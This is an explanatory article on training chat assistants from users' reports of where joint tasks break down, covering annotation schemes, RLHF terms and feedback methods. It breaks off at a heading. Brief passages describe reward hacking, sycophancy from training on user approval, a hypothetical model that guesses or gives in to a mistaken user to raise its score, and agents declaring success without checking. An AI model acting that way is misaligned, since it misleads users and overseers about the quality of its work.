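# Training conversational agents on users' reports of where collaboration breaks down

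## Breakdowns in joint tasks and how reports of them can train a model

A conversational agent is a program that people use by writing or speaking to it in ordinary language. Most current agents, including ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to generate text. People ask these agents single questions and also work with them on tasks that take many messages, such as debugging a program or planning an event. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 249,834 real conversations to learn, among other things, where such joint work breaks down.

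A breakdown is any event in a joint task that stops or slows progress towards the user's goal, whichever side caused it. Much of the earlier research puts the fault with the machine. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) summarises that work as defining a breakdown as a case where the system misunderstands the user, gives unhelpful information or stalls the task, so that the user has to keep rephrasing until something works. The wider definition is more useful here because users can also cause breakdowns by leaving things out. A report is any signal by which a user marks a breakdown, from a click on a thumbs-down button to an annoyed sentence. Developers can train the model on these reports in the hope that it stops failing in the reported way.

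### A workshop budget that goes wrong

Suppose a user is planning a one-day workshop for 12 colleagues and can spend €1,500. She asks an assistant to help her draw up the budget, but mentions neither number. One turn is a message from her and the assistant's reply.

At turn 1 the assistant lists the cost headings. At turn 2 she asks what the catering will cost. The assistant could ask how many people are coming. Instead it assumes 40 guests at €30 each and answers that catering comes to €1,200, without mentioning the 40. At turn 3 it suggests a hall for €900, and at turn 4 it puts printed materials at €600, or €15 a head. At turn 5 it adds €400 for a trainer and presents a total of €3,100. The user opens turn 6 by complaining that this is more than twice what she has. (For 12 people, with a smaller room at €250, the same plan would have cost €1,190.)

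The failure occurs at turn 2, its effect becomes visible at turn 5, and the user reports a problem at turn 6. The sum at turn 5 is correct given its inputs. The user doesn't mention guests in the complaint because they don't know that the assistant settled on a number.

The budget is invented, but language models do fail like this. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut instructions into pieces and had a second language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the models got the whole instruction at once. The models filled gaps with assumptions in early turns, proposed full solutions too soon, and then kept relying on those solutions when new information contradicted them. Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward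 and found a somewhat smaller drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured a 17% decline across ten models on questions that require combining several facts, and an 11.7% decline when the models could look up documents. All of these users were simulated. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, since their simulated user never changed its mind or went off topic.

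Tracing a user's complaint back to the mistake that caused it is a separate problem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) treats each exchange as adding a constraint to the assistant's picture of what the user wants. In its example, a traveller asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. This rules out the right flight, so every later proposal will be wrong. When the traveller rejects one, the assistant can tell that the flight is wrong but not which recorded constraint is. The paper introduces a method for estimating which one is faulty. In controlled tests with many planted errors, the method ranked a faulty constraint first in 74.4% of failed conversations, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method, but it still missed in about a quarter of them.

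A simpler policy is to blame the latest reply. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used this policy when mining complaints from chat logs, and they list it as a limitation. In the workshop budget example, it would penalize the assistant for adding correctly.

### The loop from report to retrained model

A team that wants its model to learn from the turn-6 complaint has seven things to do, in this order.

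1. Define a breakdown. The team decides which events count, precisely enough that two people would label the same conversation alike. Is the silent assumption of 40 guests already a breakdown at turn 2, or only once it costs the user something?
2. Collect reports. Some are solicited, meaning that they arrive through a channel built for them, such as a rating or a form. Others are in-conversation feedback, which users write in the course of their ordinary messages, as at turn 6.
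3. Check the reports. Someone, or some program, has to establish whether the total really was wrong for this user and which turn made it so.
4. Convert them into training data. Here the team might take the conversation up to the user's question at turn 2 and write a better reply to it, one that asks how many people are coming. A new version of a failed response, produced with the user's feedback in view, is a rewrite.
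5. Update the model on that data.
6. Test it. The new model should ask for the headcount in this conversation and for whatever is missing in others like it. It should not start asking about things the user has already said.
7. Redeploy the model. Users then report on its new failures, and the loop begins again.

A mistake early in the loop is hard to see later. If the team wrongly traces the complaint to turn 5, the resulting training example will look like any other.

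There is less doubt that training can remove failures of this general kind. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training recovered 75–100% of the performance that models lost when they received maths problems in pieces, though the smallest model lost some of its ability on complete problems. The training material came from a standard set of maths problems, so the result does not show whether training on users' complaints would have the same effect.

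### The training terms

Before developers train it to be an assistant, a language model only continues text. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through further training stages, together called post-training.

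In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given target responses. For the workshop budget, the target could be the rewritten turn 2. SFT requires a person or another model to write a good response in full.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same context, one marked as better. For example, "How many people are coming?" might be marked as better than "Catering will cost €1,200." Lambert stresses that the better response need not be correct, only better than the other. Some methods train the model directly on such pairs.

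Others first train a reward model, which reads a context and a response and returns a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, fitted these numbers so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

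Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgments, a model optimised too hard for its scores will find responses that score well without helping anyone, which is known as reward hacking. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues penalised the model for moving too far from its SFT version.

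Language models have two other recurring uses in this field. An LLM judge grades or compares responses in place of a person, and a user simulator plays the user's side of a conversation for training or testing. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used both, instructing one model to act as a user with a goal and another to grade how well the assistant engaged with that user.

### Paid raters and users with a goal of their own

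Developers usually collect preference data by paying people to judge responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. This is an efficient way to gather comparisons, since ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer what each customer had wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, writing that "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". In the RL stage, each episode ended after the model wrote one response to a prompt and received a score.

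The practice has changed less since 2022 than the models have. In the November 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert writes that developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation, although they sometimes collect one at every turn. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) similarly observes that current training still relies on quick comparisons detached from what people later do with the response. Companies have not made public how much of the judging they now leave to AI. A newer kind of RL rewards answers that a program can verify, mostly in maths and code. It would not have caught the error in the workshop budget, because no program can tell that €3,100 is wrong without knowing about the 12 colleagues and the €1,500.

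Wu and colleagues contrast the reward that ordinary preference training maximises, R(reply | history), with the one the user cares about, R*(whole conversation | g), where g is her goal. R scores each reply given the conversation so far and does not include g. A conversation can therefore score high on R at every turn and still score low on R*. For example, an assistant helping with an article may write a good introduction and then a good conclusion that do not belong to the same article.

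A rater who sees only turn 2 of the workshop conversation has to choose between a catering figure and a question about numbers, and the figure looks more helpful because the question seems to delay the answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why models so rarely ask. They had simulated users answer the clarifying question, then based the label on whether the final answer was the one that user wanted. Models trained on these labels matched users' expected answers 4–5% better than models trained on ordinary ones, a modest gain that supports the diagnosis. The problem matters in practice because requests with missing information are common. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) classified more than 23% of a sample of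 600 real requests as lacking something essential to a good answer.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes asking raters to compare whole conversations, which lengthens the span and captures effects of a reply that appear only later. This does not address g. A rater who read the first five turns of the workshop conversation would see a cooperative assistant and a budget that adds up, and would have no grounds for complaint. Only the user knows that the total is absurd, and she is not one of the raters. Herlihy and colleagues make the general point that raters cannot reliably infer what a user wants from what the user has written.

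Users sometimes judge responses too, as raters do. Lambert counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons among the most common ways of gathering feedback from the public, and some products show users two responses and ask which they prefer. Depending on the product, these clicks may help train the next model or only help evaluate it. But each click applies to a single response. If our user had pressed thumbs-down at turn 5, her click would have reflected her knowledge of the goal but, again, marked the wrong turn.

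### Two questions about the loop

The loop depends on users' reports being reliable enough to train on. The complaint at turn 6 is sincere and justified, but it doesn't identify the mistake or the turn where it happened. Other complaints will be less helpful, such as the one-word feedback "wrong" cited in *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Users can also be mistaken about the facts or reward an assistant for agreeing with them. A model trained on their approval may drift into sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Liu and colleagues describe user feedback as "noisy as a learning signal" in the title of their study.

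The other question is whether simulated users could replace real ones. Their main attraction is practicality. To judge a reply by its consequences, a developer needs to see several ways the conversation might continue, and Wu and colleagues consider it impractical to gather these from people during training. A simulator can repeat the workshop budget task a thousand times, but someone has to tell it about the 12 colleagues and the €1,500, and it then has to behave as the real user did. If it mentions the headcount at turn 1, the breakdown never occurs and the model can't learn from it. Sharma and colleagues argue that human feedback is irreplaceable because synthetic feedback misses too much of people's context and culture, whereas Wu and colleagues trained their model without any human annotation.

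## Deciding what counts as a breakdown

A team could say the workshop budget conversation broke down at turn 2, with the silent assumption, or at turn 5, with the total. It could also find nothing wrong with any of the replies, since each one answered the user's question. Which reading the team chooses depends on its categories, and the choice affects what the model can learn, because training needs a turn to correct and some idea of a better reply. If no category covers silent assumptions, annotators will pass over them, and the conversation may even enter the training data as a good example.

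Researchers have published several such schemes. The four below give quite different answers for the workshop budget.

### Can the conversation go on?

The oldest dates from October 2015, when Higashinaka, Funakoshi and colleagues ran the contest they describe in *The Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge*. Annotators read Japanese chats between people and a chat program and imagined themselves in the person's place. They then gave each of the program's replies one of three labels:

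- not a breakdown: it is easy to continue the conversation
- possible breakdown: it is difficult to continue smoothly
- breakdown: it is difficult to continue

In the paper's example, the program says that shopping alone is nice and, two replies later, that shopping with somebody is fun.

Annotators disagreed a great deal about what counted as a breakdown. Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.28 for one set of chats with 24 annotators and 0.20 for the test chats, which 30 members of the public labelled. The organisers therefore kept the full spread of votes alongside the majority verdict. Later editions used 15 to 30 annotators per turn.

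The rule for turning annotators' votes into a training label can change whether a reply counts as a breakdown. Suppose 14 of 30 annotators choose "not a breakdown", 10 choose "possible breakdown" and 6 choose "breakdown". Under the 2015 rule with a threshold of one half, no label has enough votes, so the reply counts as not a breakdown. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (Ghassel, Li and Zhu, 2025) merges the two breakdown labels first, giving them 16 of the 30 votes, so the same reply counts as a breakdown.

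Language models can now reproduce the merged labels fairly well. The best results that Ghassel and colleagues report are 85.5% accuracy on English chats and 89.0% on Japanese ones, both on a tenth of the data. But skill at one definition of breakdown does not carry over easily to another. They also tried a small detector, trained on the chat labels, on customer-service calls in which a breakdown meant that the caller hung up or asked for a human. It was right 67.2% of the time. Since about a third of the calls were breakdowns, a detector that never reported one would have done about as well on accuracy. (The calls also came as abstract codes rather than words, which can't have helped.)

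### Who does the work of understanding?

The three labels apply only to the system's replies, whereas *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) labels what both partners do. Grounding is the work two partners do to make sure they understand each other, and the paper sorts the visible parts of that work into three groups.

- **Advancing acts** build on what both sides take as understood. A direct answer is one, and so are an acknowledgement and a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?"
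- **Disambiguating acts** deal with doubt. A clarification asks or explains what someone meant. An overresponse gives more than the other person asked for, in case some of it fits.
- **Addressing acts** respond to a failure. In a repair, one partner corrects the other's misunderstanding ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"). In a reformulation, the user puts the same request in other words, and in a restart the user begins again.

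People seem to agree more easily on what to call a move than on whether a conversation can continue. Three of the paper's authors reached an average kappa of 0.71, but this was after they discussed their disagreements, many of which were about how to tell a clarification from a follow-up.

Shaikh and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini label logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Users made repairs in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% in a dataset where a person played the assistant. On WildChat, 12% of opening messages were addressing acts, but after one such message the chance that the next would be another rose to 30%.

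The paper emphasizes that models clarify in only 2% of their messages, while users do so in 6%. However, the people who played the assistant also clarified in just 2% of theirs. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a low rate of questions isn't a fault in itself. An assistant should be judged on whether it asks when the request is too vague to answer.

The same team used these categories to build RIFTS, a test that takes this into account. It contains 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. A model scores by asking for clarification where the user would otherwise have to correct or clarify something, by offering a follow-up where the task calls for joint work, and by doing neither where the request is complete. Models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 96% of the complete requests right and about 2% of the others. The team also trained a small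 model to predict trouble from the user's message alone, and added an instruction to ask questions only to the requests where it predicted trouble. This raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54% overall, compared with an average of 23% for models without this help. The result somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a predictor of the same design had selected the test requests.

### Source, response and outcome

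Shao and colleagues also record where a breakdown came from and how it ended, which the other two schemes leave out. Their data is a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai, the chat website of the AI company Anthropic, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The researchers never read the conversations. They wrote questions, a Claude model answered them for each conversation, and Anthropic's analysis tool grouped the answers and returned only the groups and their sizes.

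One question screened for any moment of "friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", including wrong outputs, unmet expectations and clarification loops. The labelling model found such a moment in 49.7% of conversations. The breakdown was attributed to the user in 19.4% of these conversations, to the assistant in 38.6% and to both in 42.0%.

Almost all the breakdowns attributed to users came from incomplete requests. Those attributed to the model came mostly from limits on what it could do (28.5% of all breakdowns) and from invented facts (8.3%). In the shared cases, the user left something out and the model misread the request, as happened with the workshop budget. The attribution is a poor guide to what training can fix. An assistant can learn to ask about an incomplete request even when the omission is entirely the user's, but feedback on its wording won't let it open a file it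 has no way to access.

Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of conversations with a breakdown. In the rest, they did things like change the subject or tell the assistant to fix the problem. Repair was the most common strategy, at 49.7% (coincidentally the same as the overall breakdown rate), followed by reformulation at 22.3%. Restarts within the same chat made up 0.8%, but the tool could not link a new chat to the one the user had abandoned. Shaikh and colleagues could make that link on WildChat, and they classed 10.7% of sessions there as restarts.

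The model also judged whether each breakdown was productive, meaning that it led to clarification, refinement or learning. It judged the outcome productive in 67.1% of cases where users asked or explained what was meant and in 61.8% where they made a repair. Some narrower strategies did better:

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
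| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |

Rewording the request without changing its substance did worse. It was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and in 40.4% when the user had also removed an image. People who can spot a flaw in the model's reasoning probably know the subject already, and a factual error is easier to correct than a missing ability, so these results don't establish that users should challenge the model more.

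The 49.7% is best read as one model's answer to one very broad question, and a narrower question would have produced a smaller number. The team checked each question against ten WildChat conversations. The model's labels agreed with the researchers' 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the questions until agreement reached 100% on the same ten, which shows only that the wording fits those conversations. A further run on 10,000 conversations measured whether the answers spread across the categories, not whether they were correct. Anthropic (2026) reports that the results are sensitive to how a question is worded, and that some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic. Claude was also judging whether Claude was at fault, and the sample leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products.

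### Breakdowns worth keeping

Two example WildChat conversations from Shao and colleagues show what the outcome label adds. In one, a user asks for a comic video script about "the NK". The assistant writes about North Korea, the user explains that NK means the Night King from *Game of Thrones*, and the assistant writes a new script about him. The label is "productive". In the other, the assistant guesses which synthesizer features in a song, the user says it sounded more like another model, and the assistant concedes that the user may be right. Although the assistant is agreeable, they never identify the synthesizer, and the label is "unproductive".

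Researchers call a slowdown that is worth the delay productive or positive friction. *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025) defines positive friction as deliberately slowing an interaction for a better long-term result, and notes that users may find it intrusive. A question at turn 2 about the number of guests would have been positive friction, and would have added one exchange.

Suppose a team uses the screening question above to find breakdowns and rewards its model for conversations without them. Clarification loops count against the model, so it can raise its score by guessing the headcount instead of asking. Unmet expectations count too, so it can raise its score by agreeing with the user. If the workshop user insisted that €1,500 would cover 40 guests, the assistant ought to object, because the catering and hall alone cost €2,100. She might well argue back. If the assistant gave in, the conversation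 would look smoother, but she would be worse off.

Something like this has already happened in ordinary training. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found that open models produced fewer grounding acts after preference training, regardless of the base model or algorithm. With one RL method, the rate fell by an average of 7.0%. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect. The models are old, but raters probably prefer a figure to a question, which would push newer models the same way.

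Counting breakdowns is therefore a bad way to judge an assistant. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, tried relating the quality of a result to the effort it took:

productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

Here z means that they standardised each quantity within its task. Cost is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the user wrote, plus half the number that the assistant wrote. They compared the most and least productive quarters of their sessions, 59 in each. Moves that slow a conversation down, such as probing questions, were about equally frequent in both, at 0.77 and 0.79 per turn, but the split between user and assistant differed. Assistants probed in 44% of their turns in the productive sessions and 27% in the unproductive ones. Users had to make almost four times as many repairs in the unproductive sessions as in the productive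 ones.

This is weaker evidence for asking more questions than it seems. Assistants probed an average of 1.81 times per session in both groups, and probes make up a larger share of productive sessions because those sessions are shorter. The definition of a productive session also counts length against it, so some of the pattern follows from the definition. The study is correlational, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. It still supports the narrower claim that the rate of slowdowns does not distinguish good sessions from bad ones.

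Disagreement can be useful in the same way. In *DocuTeam* (2026), several agents discussed a user's draft and raised problems with it. This gave users more to read and judge, but it helped them write more specific plans that better fitted their constraints. The paper recommends letting users adjust how much the agents push back, which seems right, since someone formatting a document has little need for disagreement.

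### Six failure types from two agents

The fourth scheme comes from an experiment without users. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, paired two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on four puzzles in which each partner lacked something the other had. In the hardest, one agent saw a sequence of four abstract symbols, and the other had to reproduce it without seeing it. In another, one agent saw a map and directed a partner who could move but could not see it. In the other two, the agents had to fill in a grid when each could place only one kind of symbol, and find the differences between two versions of a scene.

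The agents solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles within the 30-turn limit. Success ranged from 34% on the symbols to 80% on the scenes. GPT-4o then listed the errors in every conversation, successful or not, without mentioning the particular puzzle. A clustering program sorted the 1,621 errors by similarity. The researchers chose to divide them into three groups and split each group in two, so the final number of six was partly their choice.

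| Failure type | What goes wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Visual interpretation | Misreading the screen | 5.6% |
| Spatial reasoning | Directing the partner into an obstacle | 6.0% |
| Progress tracking | Losing track of what the pair has tried | 15.1% |
| Feedback integration | Receiving feedback but not acting on it | 21.2% |
| Verification | Declaring success without checking | 34.7% |
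| Grounding | Describing things too vaguely to be understood | 17.4% |

Ignored feedback had the closest link with failure, occurring in 78.5% of failed conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. One agent submitted a sequence, learned that two symbols were wrong, tried another, and then resubmitted the first. Failed conversations offered more chances to ignore feedback because they ran to the full 30 turns, while successful ones averaged 11. But length can't be the whole explanation, because verification errors were more common in the shorter, successful conversations (89.3% against 70.3%). A team that ranks its reported breakdowns by frequency alone could easily spend its effort on errors that agents recover from.

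Hernandez and Wilson next turned their findings into six instructions and added them to both agents' prompts. These included treating a first interpretation as a hypothesis and changing strategy after two failures. In 200 new conversations, the success rate rose to 70.5%. The overall gain is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the gains on individual puzzles are not. The experiment also didn't compare the instructions with general advice of the same length, and none of the six deals specifically with vision or spatial reasoning, so the taxonomy may explain only part of the gain.

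The experiment in *PARLEY* changed a prompt and did no training, so it shows that a list of failure types can point to an easy improvement. Both partners were GPT-4o agents, and a program had the right answer to every puzzle, so the experiment provides no evidence about which failures people notice or report.

### The workshop budget under each scheme

Applying the definitions to the workshop budget gives roughly these labels.

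| Scheme | Label | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Three breakdown labels | Turns 1–5: not a breakdown | To keep answering in this way |
| Grounding acts | Turn 2: direct answer, no clarification. Turn 6: repair by the user | To ask first when a correction is likely to follow |
| Source, response and outcome | Source: both. Response: repair. Outcome: open until the conversation ends | That vague requests and guesses go badly together, but not which reply to change |
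| Six failure types | Turn 2: grounding. Turn 5: verification | To state the assumed 40 guests, and to check the total against the user's limit |

An outside annotator and a paid rater would both miss the problem in the first five turns. The three labels suit the chat programs of 2015, whose replies often made no sense, much better than they suit fluent assistants that are wrong about the user's situation.

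Outcome labels can also exclude preventable breakdowns from training. Suppose that after the complaint the assistant asks for the headcount and arrives at the €1,190 budget. An annotator could fairly call the breakdown productive because it led to clarification and a better result. A team that trains only on unproductive breakdowns would then discard the case, even though one question at turn 2 would have prevented the breakdown.

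Of the four schemes, the grounding acts are the best starting point for training because they identify a reply and a better move to replace it. They don't specify what to ask about or show whether a user's correction was right. A team could add the source and outcome labels, as well as a label, missing from all four schemes, for whether a short question earlier would have avoided the trouble. The team would also need examples of complete requests, as in RIFTS, or the model may learn to ask a clarifying question every time.

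Under all four schemes, someone other than the user assigns the labels, with only the transcript to go on.

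## Asking users to report breakdowns

The workshop user knows the two facts that the transcript lacks. If asked at turn 5 what was wrong with the budget, she could mention the 12 colleagues and the €1,500 in one sentence. But answering would take time away from planning the workshop. A team that wants her report has to decide when to ask, what to ask for, whom else to ask and what permission to get.

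People report few breakdowns unprompted. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. The 11 who used assistants for complex tasks often retyped the request, opened a new chat or finished the job themselves. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, tended to give up. One said ChatGPT "never asked me to" give feedback, and another hadn't known that feedback was possible.

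The researchers analysed these accounts using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which are rules for cooperative conversation, and identified four barriers to good feedback. In each, the assistant and the user make things worse for each other.

- **Common ground:** the assistant drifts from the goal, and the user stops trying to bring it back.
- **Verifiability:** the assistant makes things up, and the user, who would have to check everything, checks very little.
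- **Communication:** the assistant doesn't ask what the user means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness:** the assistant does too much or too little, and the user answers with something like "try again".

A comment box alone does little to help someone who can't describe the problem, or the workshop user, who can describe hers but can't see the 40 guests.

### When to ask

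Asking users for feedback at the end of a conversation avoids interrupting them. The Alexa Prize, a contest for teams building chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant, asked users for a rating after each conversation and compared the teams by their average ratings. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) suggests improving such fixed questionnaires by asking questions that fit the conversation. A rating at the end also obscures what happened earlier. If the assistant corrected the workshop budget after turn 6, the user might well give it four stars, but if she had already left in annoyance, she would give no rating.

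Asking after every reply avoids this but interrupts the user constantly. It probably wouldn't have caught the workshop error early either, since the user had no complaint until turn 5.

The remaining option is to ask just after a failure, which requires detecting the failure. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk program that did this, called a self-feeding chatbot. After each user message, a classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied. If the estimate fell below 0.5, the program apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" It saved the answer, cleared its memory of the conversation and invited the user to pick a new topic.

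The classifier worked because people show their displeasure. After training on 1,000 rated examples, it caught 84% of the dissatisfied moments in a test, and 84% of its flags were correct. The researchers had dropped the lukewarm ratings, so the task would probably be harder in live use. They also tried asking users for feedback whenever the chatbot had low confidence in its reply. When they required at least half of the flags to be correct, this method caught only 4% of the dissatisfied moments. The chatbot often had high confidence in wrong replies, and in small talk its confidence could be low just because several replies would be acceptable.

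Hancock and colleagues then trained the chatbot to predict the answers that users gave, alongside its main task of predicting what a person would say next. They tested it on picking the real reply out of 20 candidates:

| Training examples from conversations between people | Accuracy without users' answers | With 60,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 37.8% |
| 131,000 | 44.7% | 45.8% |

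The answers helped a great deal when other data was scarce but only a little when it was plentiful. About 20,000 answers helped as much as 60,000 ordinary user messages from conversations that were going well, even though nearly half the answers weren't usable replies as written ("answer the question about having children!"). Fresh answers also helped slightly more than old ones. When the team retrained the chatbot halfway through collection, so that later answers addressed its current mistakes, accuracy was 0.4 points higher.

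In the workshop conversation, this classifier would have reacted at turn 6. If asked what the assistant should have said instead, the user would presumably have answered "something under €1,500". That is a fair correction of turn 5 but has nothing to do with turn 2. The question suits small talk, where the problem with a bad reply is usually in the reply itself. In a joint task, it should also ask about earlier turns, for example by asking what the assistant needed to know.

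Deng and Murari (2021), in *When a voice assistant asks for feedback*, studied how questions like "did that answer your question?", asked right after an interaction, affected customers' experience. They ran an A/B test, in which a company randomly gives some customers one version of a product and the rest another. The questions did not harm customers' experience in general, but their timing and frequency made a difference. Answering yes or no aloud takes much less effort than writing an explanation, so the result supports brief, occasional questions but doesn't show that long forms are harmless.

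### What to ask for

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click but conveys very little. In the reviews and online study behind *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020), people heavily criticised Netflix's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and often asked for five stars instead. A five-star rating would show more precisely how displeased the workshop user was, but it would not explain why. Some Google Assistant users wanted the assistant to ask for feedback unprompted. The paper also recommends confirming to users that their feedback had an effect.

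Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, compared several kinds of report directly. Paid workers did tasks with chatbots that could search the internet, and filled in a form after every reply. They marked each reply as good or bad. If it was bad, they described what was wrong and chose a cause: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the cause, they then wrote a better query, selected the useful part of the results, or wrote a better reply. The chatbot continued from the correction, so one early failure didn't spoil the rest of the conversation.

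The resulting dataset, FITS, covers more than 14,000 conversations. In the training data from the first round, workers found fault with 18,655 replies and attributed 65% of those faults to the search or the use of its results. If the form had asked only for a better reply, the model would have learned what to write in these cases without learning how to find it.

Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of the form and had people talk to the trained versions. The figures are the share of replies those people marked as good.

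| What the chatbot learned from | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad marks | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the part that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Those corrections plus the marks | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Correcting the part that failed helped more than rewriting the reply, and adding the one-click marks helped further. The ranking partly reflects the training methods used, because the figures for marks come from the best of three methods, while the researchers tried only one for comments and acknowledged that others might do better. Language models can now read a comment and act on it, so written comments are probably more useful today than the table suggests.

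Meta later used the feedback to help train BlenderBot 3, a chatbot more than fifty times the size of the other two. People marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B, a model of the same size that was given examples in its instructions but didn't have this training. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other conversations, so the feedback doesn't account for the whole difference.

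The workers could correct how the chatbot used search results because the form showed them the results. The workshop user would likewise need to see the assistant's assumptions. Xu and colleagues also warn that detailed questions might drive unpaid users away from the chatbot, and suggest asking them for light or free-form feedback instead.

Another approach is to help people write better feedback while they work. Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface much like ChatGPT's with seven additions. Users could:

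- highlight a passage as good or bad and comment on it
- undo and redo steps in the conversation
- open a side panel where the model asked what they meant
- reuse common instructions with one click
- get advice on a message before sending it
- ask how the model had interpreted their feedback
- compare two versions of an answer side by side

Twenty people then did two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. The tasks, such as a fellowship application, drew on personal experience that the model had no access to. The researchers coded every message in which a participant evaluated, corrected or guided the model's work.

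| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Say specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Are clearly worded | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

Model failure rates did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the interface is the likely cause of the improvement. The gain in specificity matters most for training, because it is much easier to build an example from "add a figure to the second paragraph" than from "improve the flow". The gain in length deserves less weight, because some of the extra characters may come from the highlighted passages that the program attached to users' messages.

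Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and they rated their productivity and the finished text almost the same with both systems. Volunteers in a study will put up with that effort for 20 minutes, but customers may not. The experiment also tested all seven aids together, so it can't show which a team should build first, and nobody trained a model on the feedback.

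### Whom to ask

Asking every user brings in the most reports, but the users who answer are self-selected and may not resemble the rest. With a random sample, the team can ask fewer people longer questions, and it knows how many of them ignored the request. Paid panelists will fill in long forms but usually have less at stake. The workers behind FITS, for example, chose between two tasks from a list that workers had written in advance, so a worker could ask about gravel for someone else's driveway and lose nothing if the advice was bad.

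Members of a paid panel can also bring their own tasks. For *ThoughtTrace* (May 2026), Jin, Li and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked each to think of two everyday tasks they wanted an AI's help with. Participants had ten minutes for each task and talked to one of 20 models without knowing which. They could click a button under each message they sent to note why they wrote it, and one under each reply to note their reaction. The model never saw these notes. The study produced 2,155 conversations with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

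Most notes were only a few words long, and 72.2% of the reactions were plain approval. The complaints were mainly about missing or irrelevant content (11.9%), presentation (6.4%) and answers that were too long, detailed or broad (6.1%). Participants never told the assistant about many of these complaints. One participant, a beginner musician, noted that the answers had too many bullet points, then asked for advice on jazz and classical music in the next message without mentioning the bullet points.

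Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the conversation and asked them to guess the participant's notes. For reactions, the models also saw the participant's next message if there was one. An LLM judge scored each guess from 1 (no overlap with the real note) to 5 (the same meaning). Guesses averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, so the typical guess had something in common with the note but missed its main point. There is no figure for how well another person would have done, and a good guess at a vague note might also score low. Even so, a team that has a model write users' complaints for them should expect many to be wrong.

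The notes also helped the same models predict what participants would write next. The models' average score rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100 on examples whose notes a judge had rated informative.

### What the private notes added to training

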